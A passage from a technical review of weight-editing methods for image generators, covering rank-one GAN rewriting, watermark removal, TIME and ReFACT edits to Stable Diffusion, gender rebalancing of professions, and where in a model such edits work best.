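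Side effects depend on more than the direction. A direct search for Λ also stays within the directions given by the formula, but it disturbed the rest of the picture three to five times as much as projected gradient descent did. For a fixed d, side effects at the edited layer grow in proportion to Λ, so the direct search presumably ended up with larger values of Λ.

The edits varied a lot in how often they produced the intended change. Turning domes into spires worked almost everywhere, but the edit counted as a success wherever the segmentation network classified the former dome as building, so a plain roof would also have passed. Turning domes into trees succeeded for slightly less than half of the pixels.

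The smile edit is probably the weakest of the three, although it looks best in the table. Before the edit, 78.37% of the faces were already smiling, and the edit raised that total by 6 points. That is a little over a quarter of the 21.63% that weren't smiling, while copying pixels converted about three quarters of them. However, the classifier doesn't measure whether a closed-mouth smile became an open one, which was part of the edit's purpose.

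Crowd workers also compared pairs of images for realism, casting 1,000 votes per comparison. For smiles, they preferred the fine-tuned model's image to the rewritten model's in only 8.7% of votes, and the version with copied pixels in 9.8%. They preferred the unedited image in 50.9%, so the smile edit did not measurably reduce realism. For spires, they preferred the unedited image in 63.8% of votes, so that edit did reduce realism somewhat. The team held no vote on the tree edit, which puts trees on top of towers and isn't expected to look realistic.

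### Removing watermarks

The same church generator sometimes draws faint text across the middle or along the bottom of a picture, because some of its training photographs had watermarks. This text allows a direct comparison between rewriting and unit ablation.

Bau and colleagues marked the text in ten generated images and ranked the units by how specifically they responded to it. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images:

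| Edit | Text in the middle | Text at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units switched off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units switched off | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one update | 0 | 0 |

Switching off 60 units also began to alter the churches themselves. The rank-one update removed all the text the team could see and, judging by the published examples, changed little else.

The update's target was a picture made by ablation, in which switching off 30 units had removed the watermark. The team expected the update to approximate that result only loosely, and were surprised that it worked better than the ablation.

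A likely reason is that a watermark corresponds to a combination of units, most of which also help to draw other things. Switching off a unit removes everything it contributes, whereas a rank-one update responds to the combination. Bau and colleagues show that the rule for ranking units follows from the same calculation as d if C is replaced with a matrix that records how much each unit varies but not how units vary together. Ablation therefore ignores the off-diagonal entries of C, which kept the tower's output from changing in the example with domes and towers.

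Although no watermarks appeared in 1,000 images, the model may still draw them at a rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Even that would be a large improvement on the original rate, which was 64 in 1,000 counting only text in the middle of the image.

### Reversing the effect of a window

The edits so far change what the generator produces at a particular place, but the most ambitious experiment targeted a relationship between two distant places. In a Progressive GAN that generates kitchens, adding a window to a wall also makes reflections appear on shiny tabletops. The generator has learned a rule that resembles the physics of light, and Bau and colleagues tried to reverse it.

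The researchers generated two versions of each of 15 kitchens, one with the window units forced on and one with them forced off. A person marked the table areas where the reflected light differed. An optimisation then changed the weights of one layer so that these areas would be dark when the window was there and bright when it wasn't. The researchers ran this optimisation separately for every layer and kept layer 6, where a rank-one change came closest to the target.

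In the published pictures, adding a window to an image from the edited model weakens the reflections, and removing the window strengthens them. These pictures are the only evidence for the reversal. The team did not report how often it works in new kitchens or how much else changes, although they had both measurements for the domes. The test would not be hard, since a program could measure the brightness of tabletops in thousands of image pairs.

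This experiment also supports the memory theory less than the others do. The direction of the change came from an optimisation that repeatedly reduced the weight change to its best rank-one approximation, not from C⁻¹k*. The experiment shows that a very small change to one layer can reverse a relationship across the picture, at least in some kitchens, but not that the formula would have given that change.

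### New shapes, bicycles and snowy roads

Copying and pasting can't express every change. For example, a user who wants cats with longer, curlier ears has no such ears to copy. In *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022) instead let the user warp up to ten generated pictures into the desired shape by dragging points on them. They then trained a change to one layer so that the generator reproduced the warped pictures.

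They still made a low-rank change to a single layer, but instead of computing its direction with a formula, they learned both factors of the update through training, which takes 20 to 40 minutes instead of eight seconds. The update has rank 50. At ranks 1 and 5, the edited model did not produce sharp changes to the cats' ears. Creating a new shape evidently requires changing more than one association, unlike removing a watermark.

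Wang and colleagues tried the 2020 method on the same tasks and found that it did not change the shapes of objects. For cats, the LPIPS distance to the desired result in the warped region was 0.30 with their method and 0.53 with the older one at both rank 1 and rank 50, so raising the rank alone did not help. Outside that region the distances were close, at 0.08 with their method and 0.10 to 0.11 with the older one. They attribute the failure to the older method's training target, which they describe as specialised for copying and pasting.

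Some edits did not work as intended. When the researchers warped only the left ear in the training pictures, the edited model could not produce the change. When they hid the right half of each picture during training, the model changed both ears, even though it had seen no examples of right ears. They attributed this to the original generator's bias towards symmetry. The two ears may produce nearly the same key in the layer's memory, in which case the layer cannot treat them differently. An attempt to give houses hourglass-shaped windows affected only a few of the windows, perhaps because windows vary too much to share a key.

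Edits can be combined by adding their weight changes. Adding the changes from two separately edited models, one with a new face shape and one with new eyes, produced cats with both. This would be expected if a memory is a sum of terms, but Wang and colleagues were surprised that it worked in a nonlinear network.

*CreativeGAN* (Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari, 2021) automated the choice of what to copy. The researchers trained a StyleGAN2 on bicycle images, generated 1,000 designs and picked the 20 that differed most from their nearest neighbours in the training data. A segmentation network identified which part made each bicycle unusual, such as the frame or the handlebars. The program then applied the 2020 method at rank 15 to spread that part to the generator's other bicycles.

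Both of their novelty measures rose in six of seven such edits, but neither measure distinguishes an original bicycle from a broken one. Copying an unusual frame often distorted the wheels slightly, and some saddles disappeared with the most extreme frame. The handlebar edits caused no visible distortion elsewhere. Rashad and colleagues think this is because the generator represents handlebars separately from the other parts but mixes frames with wheels. If so, the keys for frames and wheels overlap, and we would expect the formula to cause some spillover.

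The method also works on image classifiers, where side effects are easier to count because every test image has a correct label. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) used a single altered picture of a police van to make a rank-one edit, so that a classifier would process snow on a road as it processes the road itself. The classifier became better at recognising other vehicles in snow, while fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help. On 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, such as pictures of skis, the edited classifier got only three fewer right than the original.

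### Whether removed objects come back

A removed object could return because a rank-one update changes a layer's output only to the extent that the input k has a component along d. If dᵀk is zero, the output is unchanged. With 512 input units, d covers one dimension, and the layer's response to the other 511 stays the same. This keeps side effects small, but any random vector that leads the generator to a watermark through features perpendicular to d would still produce the watermark.

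Whether the generator ever produces such features needs to be tested experimentally, but the removal of glasses gives a hint. Bau and colleagues report that the edit removed most glasses but left the side pieces on some faces, along with the distortion that lenses cause in the skin behind them. The side pieces and the distortion may well have different keys from the front of the frame.

Kong and Chaudhuri (2023) ran the closest test of a rewritten GAN in *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models*, using DM-GAN, which generates pictures of birds from captions. They wanted certain words to lose their effect, so that "blue", for example, would produce a red bird. They compared an adapted version of rewriting with their own method, which retrains only the parts of the network that process the caption.

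They then attacked both models by replacing words in the caption, one at a time over 16 rounds, always keeping the replacement that brought the picture closest to the original meaning. An attack succeeds if the picture matches the original caption better than the harmless one. The "before" columns below show how often this was already true without an attack, and are derived from another score in the same study.

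| Words removed | Rewriting, before | Rewriting, after attack | Kong and Chaudhuri, before | Kong and Chaudhuri, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 39.8% | 81.1% | 10.3% | 35.5% |
| Long beak, white belly | 48.6% | 92.8% | 16.4% | 50.3% |
| Yellow, red | 60.3% | 95.5% | 23.0% | 59.9% |
| Blue wings, red wings | 84.9% | 97.4% | 28.3% | 65.7% |

The attack rates for rewriting are high partly because the edit never removed much of the content. For coloured wings, it had hardly worked even before the attack. Some successes may also be pictures that fool the scoring networks without showing a blue bird, because the attack optimises a similarity score between picture and caption, and a similar score determines whether it has succeeded. Even so, the rise from 40% to 81% for "blue" suggests that rewriting suppressed the colour for the original captions without making it hard to produce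 with other wording.

The experiment is not entirely fair to rewriting, which Bau and colleagues designed for generators that take no text. Kong and Chaudhuri suspect that rewriting fails here because it edits the main image network, where information from different captions is hard to separate. The rewritten model's pictures were also blurry, although they scored higher than the original model's on the Inception Score, a common measure of image quality.

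Searching over random vectors is a more direct test for a GAN without text. Moon, Cho and Kim (2023) ran such a search in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, though on a model they had edited by fine-tuning. They trained a face generator to stop drawing people with a fringe. Among 10,000 random images, the share with a fringe fell from 3.54% to 0.96%. They then adjusted each random vector in 50 small steps to try to make a classifier detect a fringe, and checked the result with a second classifier.

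After this search, 5.54% of the edited model's images had a fringe, more than the original model produced without a search. The same search on the original model gave 14.28%. Fine-tuning therefore made fringes harder to find but did not remove the generator's ability to draw them.

Bau and colleagues do not report a search of this kind on a rewritten model, and neither do the later projects that used their method on GANs without text input. Such a search would need only a watermark classifier and the edited church generator, and it would show whether the 511 untouched dimensions matter in practice.

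## Changing what a short prompt implies by editing cross-attention

Stable Diffusion draws red roses for the prompt "a pack of roses", although the prompt doesn't mention a colour. Orgad and colleagues call this an implicit assumption. Their 2023 method, TIME, replaces such an assumption by recomputing W_K and W_V in every cross-attention layer, so that the same prompt produces blue roses.

In the GAN work, users specified an edit by painting on images. In TIME, the memory key is a text embedding, so users can specify an edit with text alone. They supply a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". TIME needs no example images because Stable Diffusion can already draw blue roses when prompted. It takes the attention keys and values that the model computes for the destination prompt and uses them as targets for the source prompt.

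### Pairing the tokens of two prompts

The destination prompt has one more token than the source prompt, so TIME has to work out which embeddings correspond. It matches each source token to the same token in the destination prompt and discards the embedding of "blue":

| Source prompt | Match in the destination prompt | Is the embedding different? |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker, "a", "pack", "of" | The same four tokens | No |
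| "roses" | "roses", now after "blue" | Yes |
| End marker | End marker | Yes |
| Padding | Padding | Yes |

The colour survives because the text encoder mixes information between tokens. *STEDiff* (2026) explains that each token can take in information only from the tokens before it. The tokens before "blue" therefore have the same embeddings in both prompts, so their targets are the outputs they already had.

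The tokenizer pads short prompts to 77 positions by repeating the end marker. The team's code on Hugging Face pairs all 77 positions, not just the words. For the two rose prompts, four pairs are identical and 73 differ, but only one of those 73 pairs represents a word.

The other 72 may matter more than the word does. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) replaced parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text input with zeros. Zeroing the end marker and padding badly degraded the images, while zeroing the words left them similar to the originals. This is because CLIP's training optimises only the embedding of the end marker, which has to summarise the whole caption, and the padding positions hold near copies of it. Kim and No worked mainly with prompts for which the model reproduces a training image, so the balance may differ for ordinary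 prompts. Still, much of the "blue" probably reaches the picture through positions that contain no word, so editing "roses" alone might achieve little.

The code also treats "an" as "a", so that "an apple" lines up with "a green apple". It adds three longer versions of each prompt, beginning "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of". One edit therefore uses 4 × 77 = 308 pairs of embeddings.

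### The loss and its minimum

Let cᵢ be a source embedding and cᵢ* its match in the destination prompt. The target attention key is kᵢ* = W_K cᵢ*, computed with the original matrix. TIME looks for the matrix W′ that minimises

Σ ‖W′cᵢ − kᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

where W is the original W_K. The first term measures how far the new attention keys are from their targets. The second adds up the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix, and the positive number λ sets how heavily they count. The problem for W_V is the same, with targets vᵢ* = W_V cᵢ*. Each matrix has its own loss, so the 32 matrices in the 16 layers can be solved separately.

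To find the minimum, we set the derivative with respect to W′ to zero and drop a factor of 2:

Σ (W′cᵢ − kᵢ*)cᵢᵀ + λ(W′ − W) = 0

Collecting the terms that contain W′ gives

W′(λI + Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ) = λW + Σ kᵢ*cᵢᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, and so

W′ = (λW + Σ kᵢ*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse always exists. For any nonzero vector x, xᵀ(λI + Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ)x equals λ‖x‖² + Σ(cᵢᵀx)², which is positive, so the matrix does not map x to zero. The minimum is therefore unique, although Orgad and colleagues found the calculation numerically unstable for λ below 0.01.

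Subtracting W shows what the edit adds:

W′ − W = Σ (kᵢ* − Wcᵢ)cᵢᵀ (λI + Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The four identical pairs add nothing to the sum on the left, because their outputs already equal their targets. But they appear inside the inverse, where they reduce the edit's effect on "a", "pack", "of" and the start marker. The start marker has the same embedding in every prompt, so this protects one position of every prompt. The other 76 positions of the empty prompt, which the model uses for guidance, are not protected this way.

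The inverse plays the same role as C⁻¹ in the GAN formula, but C recorded the features the layer usually receives, while TIME has only λI, which treats all directions alike. The formula has no term for poppies or any other word that should keep its meaning. Later methods put the embeddings of ordinary text where TIME has λI, as in the formula in *ACE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025). One such method is UCE, which *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes as a generalisation of TIME.

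### How far an edit spreads

The simplest case has a single source embedding c of length 1. Multiplying c by λI + ccᵀ gives (λ + 1)c, so the formula reduces to a rank-one update:

W′ = W + (k* − Wc)cᵀ / (1 + λ)

For another embedding x of length 1, cᵀx is the cosine of the angle between x and c. Its output therefore moves by the wanted change, k* − Wc, multiplied by the cosine and divided by 1 + λ:

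| Embedding | Cosine with c | Shift at λ = 0.1 | Shift at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | 1 | 91% | 50% |
| A close neighbour | 0.6 | 55% | 30% |
| A distant one | 0.1 | 9% | 5% |

In the green-dog edit, "a puppy" should change and "a cat" should not. If both have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "a dog", both move by 55%. The formula distinguishes them only by this similarity, so the edit cannot generalise to "a puppy" without spreading equally to "a cat".

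A larger λ shrinks both shifts by the same factor, but it can still help because the picture doesn't change in proportion to the shift. If "a puppy" is slightly closer to "a dog" than "a cat" is, there may be a value of λ at which puppies turn green and cats don't. In one published example, an edit moves cows to a beach. With a small λ, it moves goats there too. A large λ leaves the goats where they were, but it also stops the edit from working on cows in paintings.

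The real calculation is less tidy than this, partly because text embeddings are much longer than 1. For a single embedding of length L, the edited output moves L²/(L² + λ) of the way to its target. At length 30, a λ of 0.1 moves it 99.99% of the way, and it would take a λ of 900 to halve the shift. The ablation study by Orgad and colleagues, on eight edits that they kept for tuning, fits this picture:

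| λ | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 1,000 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 100 halved generality and increased specificity by only 9 points. This poor trade-off suggests that the puppies and the cats are at similar distances from the dogs.

Editing W_V alone gave a similar trade-off, with 59.8% generality and 69.4% specificity at λ = 0.1. The team chose to edit both matrices with λ = 0.1 because that gave the best harmonic mean of the two scores. Fine-tuning the text encoder did worse on both measures, with 57.9% generality and 47.4% specificity at its best overall setting.

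### The test on 104 edits

TIMED, a dataset written to test TIME, contains 147 edits such as "a dog" to "a green dog" or "a pizza" to "a square pizza". Each edit comes with five related prompts whose images should change and five neighbouring prompts whose images should not. 43 edits were dropped because the unedited model could not reliably draw the target even when the prompt specified it. Each of the remaining 104 was applied to a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

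The last column of the table is an upper bound. It shows the unedited model's results when the efficacy and generality prompts state the new attribute explicitly.

| Measure | Unedited | TIME | Explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.50% | 88.10% | 98.08% |
| Generality | 12.33% | 69.04% | 94.72% |
| Specificity | 90.13% | 68.34% | 90.13% |
| FID (lower is better) | 12.67 | 12.10 | 12.67 |
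| CLIP score | 31.24 | 30.88 | 31.24 |

The edit usually works on the prompt itself and also takes effect in about two thirds of the images for related prompts. But it reduces specificity. CLIP assigned about 10% of the images for neighbouring prompts to the wrong text before the edit and about 32% afterwards. The phrase "minimal effect on unrelated generations" in the paper's abstract is hard to reconcile with that increase unless "unrelated" excludes close neighbours.

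FID did not get worse, but it could hardly have detected this kind of damage. The team computed it from 30,000 ordinary photo captions, about 289 for each edited model, and few of those captions would mention the edited object or anything close to it. The result shows that the edit leaves the model's general image quality intact, but it gives little evidence about whether an edit to cows, for example, also changes goats.

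He, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated the test in *Minimal, Local, and Robust* and obtained almost the same scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 87.2% for efficacy, 69.9% for generality and 66.5% for specificity. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the edit failed completely at the default λ. After a search they settled on λ = 50, which gave 81.0% for efficacy, 51.4% for generality and 79.4% for specificity. Generality was much lower than on 1.4 and specificity was higher, so the larger model still had a trade-off between the two.

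Experiments by He and colleagues also show that the specificity score combines side effects on prompts that contain the edited word with side effects on prompts that don't. They propose a different edit, which changes only the input vector of the edited word, so a prompt without that word gives exactly the same image as before. Specificity still fell from 88.6% to 77.1% with their method, so some of the neighbouring prompts must contain the edited word. One of their examples is an edit to "ice cream" that changes "a bucket of ice". A good part of TIME's 22-point drop may come from the same prompts, where it is less obvious that the image should stay the same.

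Results also depend on the scoring method. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, replaced the two-way CLIP test, which can pass an image that matches neither text well. Their test passes an image only if its match with the new text scores no more than two standard deviations below the average for images generated from an explicit prompt. By this standard, TIME scored 84.5% for efficacy, 79.1% for generality and 82.0% for specificity.

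These figures look better than the original ones, but the unedited model also scored much higher, at 25.8% for efficacy and 50.9% for generality. TIME therefore raises generality by 28 points instead of 57, and lowers specificity by 13 points instead of 22. The effects go in the same direction in both tests, but their size depends a great deal on the scorer.

Orgad and colleagues designed TIME for one edit at a time, and multiple edits interfere with each other. When they made 82 edits in one calculation, with λ raised to 1,000, efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity fell to 47%. In tests by He and colleagues, applying 77 edits one after another produced images of pure noise. Each new edit starts from the matrices left by the previous one, so the λ term no longer keeps the weights near their original values, and the changes can build up.

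### Why an edit needs a model that can draw the target

TIME's targets come from the model's own response to the destination prompt, so the edit can only redirect a prompt to something the model can already generate. If the model produces a round pizza for "a square pizza", then editing "a pizza" to imply "a square pizza" still produces a round one.

Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between how well the unedited model drew each target from an explicit prompt and how well the edit worked. Squaring it gives 0.53, so differences in the model's ability to draw the target account for roughly half of the variation in success between edits.

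Part of that correlation could come from CLIP, which scores both the explicit prompts and the edited ones. If it can't tell a square pizza from a round one, both scores will be low whatever the pictures look like. But the explanation also has support beyond the CLIP scores. He and colleagues use the same kind of target in their own method, and when they tried to make mushrooms purple by default, the results lost the shape of a mushroom. They attribute this to how rarely purple mushrooms appear.

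The team kept an edit in the dataset only if CLIP recognised the target in at least 80% of the images from explicit prompts, which excluded 29% of the edits. The 88.10% efficacy therefore applies to things that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could already draw well. This filter is reasonable for testing an editing method, but a user with an arbitrary request should expect a lower rate.

Matching tokens also requires the destination prompt to contain the words of the source prompt. An edit from "the president of the United States" to "Tim Cook" has no words to match. Gu and colleagues tested an adapted version of TIME on 100 such edits, and it succeeded on the edited prompt only 3.5% of the time.

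### Rebalancing the genders of professions

Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed women in only 4% of its images for prompts about a CEO, but in 99.2% of those for prompts about a housekeeper. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that FLUX, a later text-to-image model, also has severe gender bias for carpenters and judges.

Orgad and colleagues treated the gender a model gives to a profession as another implicit assumption. The source prompt was "a CEO" and the destination prompt was "a female CEO", or the male version for professions that the model draws mostly as women. Unlike the rose edit, this one aimed for an equal split between men and women. A full edit would just replace male CEOs with female ones.

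The parameter λ controls how far the edit moves the attention keys and values from "a CEO" toward "a female CEO". A moderate λ moves them only part of the way, and the random starting noise then presumably determines which gender appears in a given image. For each of 35 professions, the team searched for the λ that came closest to gender balance on prompts such as "A photo of a CEO". The chosen values ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks.

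They then measured the share of women on five other prompts, such as "a CEO laughing". The deviation for one profession is how far that share is from 50%, in percentage points, divided by 50, so 0 means balance and 1 means every image shows the same gender. The table gives the share of women for six professions and the average deviation for all 35.

| Profession | Unedited | Edited alone | All edited at once |
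|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 4.0% | 35.2% | 33.3% |
| Farmer | 2.4% | 49.6% | 33.3% |
| Lawyer | 28.8% | 61.6% | 50.0% |
| Hairdresser | 72.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% |
| Teacher | 84.8% | 35.2% | 25.0% |
| Housekeeper | 99.2% | 56.0% | 83.3% |
| Average deviation | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The average deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.28. Each measurement used only about 40 images, so even a perfect method would average about 0.13, the deviation expected from 40 fair coin tosses. Randomly adding "male" or "female" to the prompts gave a deviation of 0.14.

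Individual professions varied widely around the average. Farmers ended up almost exactly balanced. Nurses stayed at 92% women, and construction workers rose only from 1.6% to 11.2%. The edit overshot for teachers, who went from 84.8% women to 35.2%, and for tailors, who went from 25.6% to 70.4%. Six professions, including counsellors and designers, ended up further from balance than before, and all six had started close to it.

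The overshoots probably arise because a λ that balances one prompt doesn't balance another. For example, a λ tuned on photographs of teachers need not suit prompts for laughing teachers. The wording alone can change the share of women considerably, from 36% for "a painting of a baker" to 76% for "a baker in the workplace".

In *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment*, He, Zhang and Zhao (2024) repeated the experiment with six professions and got similar results. The average deviation fell from 0.60 to 0.31, and the edit again overshot for teachers, from 80.6% women to 24.2%. They also had the gender CLIP assigned in 100 images checked by people, who found no errors. That makes these results more trustworthy than the scores for object edits.

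The edits responded to context. Rebalancing "physician" also changed the gender balance for surgeons and neurologists, but "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women. Edits towards men left prompts of the form "a female [profession]" almost unchanged, with 99.7% women, down from 100%. Edits towards women affected the corresponding male prompts slightly more, reducing the share of men from 94% to 88.4%.

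Rebalancing all the professions in one calculation worked much less well, with an average deviation of 0.48. One reason is that editing one profession also changes others with similar embeddings. An edit that made software developers more often female had the same effect on CEOs, so CEOs are shifted twice if the calculation also includes an edit for them. Professions with the same stereotype influenced each other most. The other reason is that a joint calculation has only one λ, while individual professions had needed values up to a hundred million times apart.

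## Choosing where in the model to write the edit

TIME recomputes all 32 text matrices of Stable Diffusion's U-Net without testing which ones matter for a given prompt. If the model stored the colour of roses mainly in one layer, editing that layer alone might work better and change less. Several teams have looked for such places in the cross-attention layers and in the text encoder that feeds them.

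Kim and Qi note that a CLIP text encoder with a concept erased also works in other generators that use CLIP. But the erasure lasts only until someone puts the original encoder back.

### Writing a fact into the text encoder

Stable Diffusion's text encoder has 12 blocks. Each block contains a self-attention layer, where tokens take in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edits a single MLP matrix to update facts, such as making "the President of the United States" produce Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump.

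An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. ReFACT treats the second matrix, W, as a memory and changes it with the rank-one update from the GAN work, W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. C summarises the matrix's inputs for Wikipedia text, which lets the formula limit how much the edit affects ordinary language. The key k* is the matrix's input at the last token of the subject, "States". Arad and colleagues average it over several prompts, such as "An image of the President of the United States", so that it doesn't depend on one wording.

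TIME can copy its targets from the destination prompt, but ReFACT has to search for the memory value v*. It does so by gradient descent, in up to 100 steps:

1. Put a trial vector v in place of the MLP's output at "States" and run the rest of the encoder.
2. Read the resulting embedding of the end marker.
3. Measure its distance to the end-marker embeddings of the target, "Joe Biden", and of contrastive examples, which include "Donald Trump" and unrelated captions such as "A cat".
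4. Adjust v to reduce exp(d₁) / Σ exp(dⱼ), where d₁ is the distance to the target and the sum covers the target and all the contrastive examples.

With a single contrastive example, equal distances give a loss of 0.5, while distances of 1 to Biden and 3 to Trump give 0.12. The search therefore moves the prompt towards Biden and away from Trump. One edit takes up to two minutes, much longer than TIME takes, but it changes only 0.24% of the model's weights, compared with 1.95% for TIME.

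### ReFACT against TIME

Arad and colleagues created the Roles and Appearances Dataset (RoAD) to test such edits. Its 100 edits change either who holds a role, such as Prince of Wales, or how a thing looks, such as making an apple look like an avocado. They also tested both methods on TIMED.

| Dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoAD | Unedited | 1.15% | 3.76% | 99.36% | 12.67 |
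| RoAD | TIME | 52.18% | 42.74% | 75.36% | 17.56 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.38% | 86.80% | 95.44% | 12.47 |
| TIMED | Unedited | 4.27% | 6.21% | 95.68% | 12.67 |
| TIMED | TIME | 83.23% | 64.08% | 75.95% | 12.10 |
| TIMED | ReFACT | 98.19% | 88.02% | 79.18% | 12.48 |

The large gap on RoAD is partly an artefact, because TIME needs a destination prompt that repeats the words of the source prompt. Arad and colleagues could write one for roles, such as "Joe Biden as the President of the United States", but not for appearances, so there they had TIME edit only the padding. The comparison on TIMED is fairer. ReFACT still leads by 24 points in generalisation, but its lead in specificity is 3 points, compared with 20 on RoAD.

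TIME's scores on TIMED also differ from those Orgad and colleagues published. Efficacy and generality are about 5 points lower here, and specificity is about 8 points higher. However, the two papers report similar changes from the unedited model. TIME raises efficacy by 79 points in one paper and 78 in the other, raises generality by 58 and 57, and lowers specificity by 20 and 22. The CLIP classifier that scored the images probably accounts for most of the difference in the raw scores.

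Arad and colleagues conclude that ReFACT does better than TIME because of the component it edits. Their evidence is that TIME did worse when they made it more like ReFACT, either by aiming directly at the target prompt or by editing only the end marker. But other differences remained, because ReFACT also optimises its target through the rest of the encoder and includes C in its formula. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

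Another of their experiments suggests that a successful edit depends on more than its location. They fine-tuned the same kind of MLP matrix towards the same contrastive goal, so that the Tower of Pisa would look like the Eiffel Tower. For "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa", the model then drew the tower without the couple. It also drew the Eiffel Tower for "The Statue of Liberty".

After 90 edits in a row, ReFACT's scores on all three measures were only slightly lower than for single edits, whereas TIME breaks down under successive edits. Some individual ReFACT edits did weaken, such as one that turned carnations into foxgloves, which was weaker after 20 edits.

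### Faces, and the best layer

ReFACT's worst failures involve people. An edit that gave a celebrity glasses also changed the rest of the face so much that it no longer looked like the same person. TIME added the glasses and preserved the face better. Editing a different layer of the encoder helped only slightly or not at all. ReFACT replaces what one layer contributes at the last token of the name. This may discard details of the face as well as the absence of glasses, but nobody has tested this explanation.

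The choice of layer made little difference to whether an edit worked. Arad and colleagues tried 11 layers, numbered from 0, and efficacy was at least 91% in all of them. Generality varied more, from 68% to 81% on TIMED and from 83% to 97% on RoAD. They chose layer 9 for TIMED and layer 7 for RoAD. These choices are not very firm, since the search on RoAD used only ten edits, and on TIMED layer 10 scored almost the same as layer 9.

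The result was different for facial expressions. The team edited one layer at a time to make "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" show each of six emotions, and generated 50 images for each emotion. The emotions were clearest after edits to the early layers and became less clear with edits to deeper layers. The best layer therefore depends on what the edit is meant to change.

### Tracing a style through the model

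Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, chose the layer before editing. They used causal tracing, a method from research on language models, which compares three runs of the generator:

1. In the clean run, the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh" produces the expected picture.
2. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the word embedding of "Van Gogh" removes the style.
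3. In the restored run, the prompt is still corrupted, but one layer's activations come from the clean run. If the style returns, the layer counts as causal.

The style counts as having returned if the CLIP score between the image and the original caption passes a threshold based on people's ratings of a small set of images. Basu and colleagues traced objects, styles, colours and actions in Stable Diffusion.

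In the U-Net, the causal layers were scattered and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object, a colour or an action. Most cross-attention layers were not causal, although TIME edits these layers and usually succeeds. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because tracing restores one layer at a time while the other 15 still receive the corrupted text, whereas TIME changes all 16.

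In the text encoder, tracing found that the first self-attention layer, at the subject's last token, was the only causal location for all four attributes. The team's editing method, DiffQuickFix, changes only that layer's output matrix, W_out. It uses TIME's formula. The memory key is the matrix's input at the last subject token of the original caption, and the target is the matrix's unedited output for the replacement caption. Computing the edit takes less than a second. Removing 50 artists at once lowered the CLIP score between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

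Basu and colleagues then applied the same edit to the self-attention layers of the other 11 blocks, and none worked. This is direct evidence that tracing can find the right layer for a given method.

### When tracing does not predict the result

ReFACT makes that conclusion harder to generalise. It edits the same text encoder, but in MLP layers that tracing had marked as not causal, and the edits work in every layer Arad and colleagues tried.

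The likely reason is how each method chooses its target. Each layer of the encoder adds its output to a running total. By the sixth block, that total already contains information about Van Gogh, and attention has copied some of it to later tokens. DiffQuickFix copies the sixth block's output from another caption, which changes that block's contribution but leaves the earlier ones in place. ReFACT instead searches for a vector that produces the right final embedding, so it can compensate for those earlier contributions. If this is correct, DiffQuickFix's failures in later layers show that its targets don't work there, not that those layers are unsuitable for editing.

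*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) provides similar evidence from language models. It reports that the success of an edit was "essentially unrelated" to where causal tracing located the fact. The relationship was strongest in a variant of the task called Fact Forcing, but even there tracing explained only a small fraction of the differences in success. The choice of layer mattered much more, so some layers are better to edit than others, but tracing doesn't identify them. The study covers two language models, and its conclusion may not carry over to image generators.

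Tracing also stopped producing clear results in newer generators. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found no single causal location in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder.

### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

The 2024 team replaced tracing with a simpler test, LocoGen. It gives most cross-attention layers the original prompt, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", and gives a few neighbouring layers a prompt without the style. If the style disappears from the image, those layers control it. It tries every group of neighbouring layers of a given size and looks for the smallest size that works.

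In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two of the 16 layers were enough to control a given type of content. The pair starting at layer 8 controlled style, and the pair starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts. In Stable Diffusion XL, three to five of the 70 layers were enough. In DeepFloyd, the location varied within a single type of content. For example, layers from 6 onwards controlled how the model depicted the British monarch, and layers from 12 onwards controlled how it depicted the US president.

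This test resembles an edit more closely than tracing does. An edit to W_K and W_V makes a layer respond to one prompt as if it had received another, and LocoGen tests that effect by giving the layer the other prompt before any weights change.

Five people compared 132 pairs of images and reported a change in 92.58% of cases. That figure counts every rating above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and complete changes were less common:

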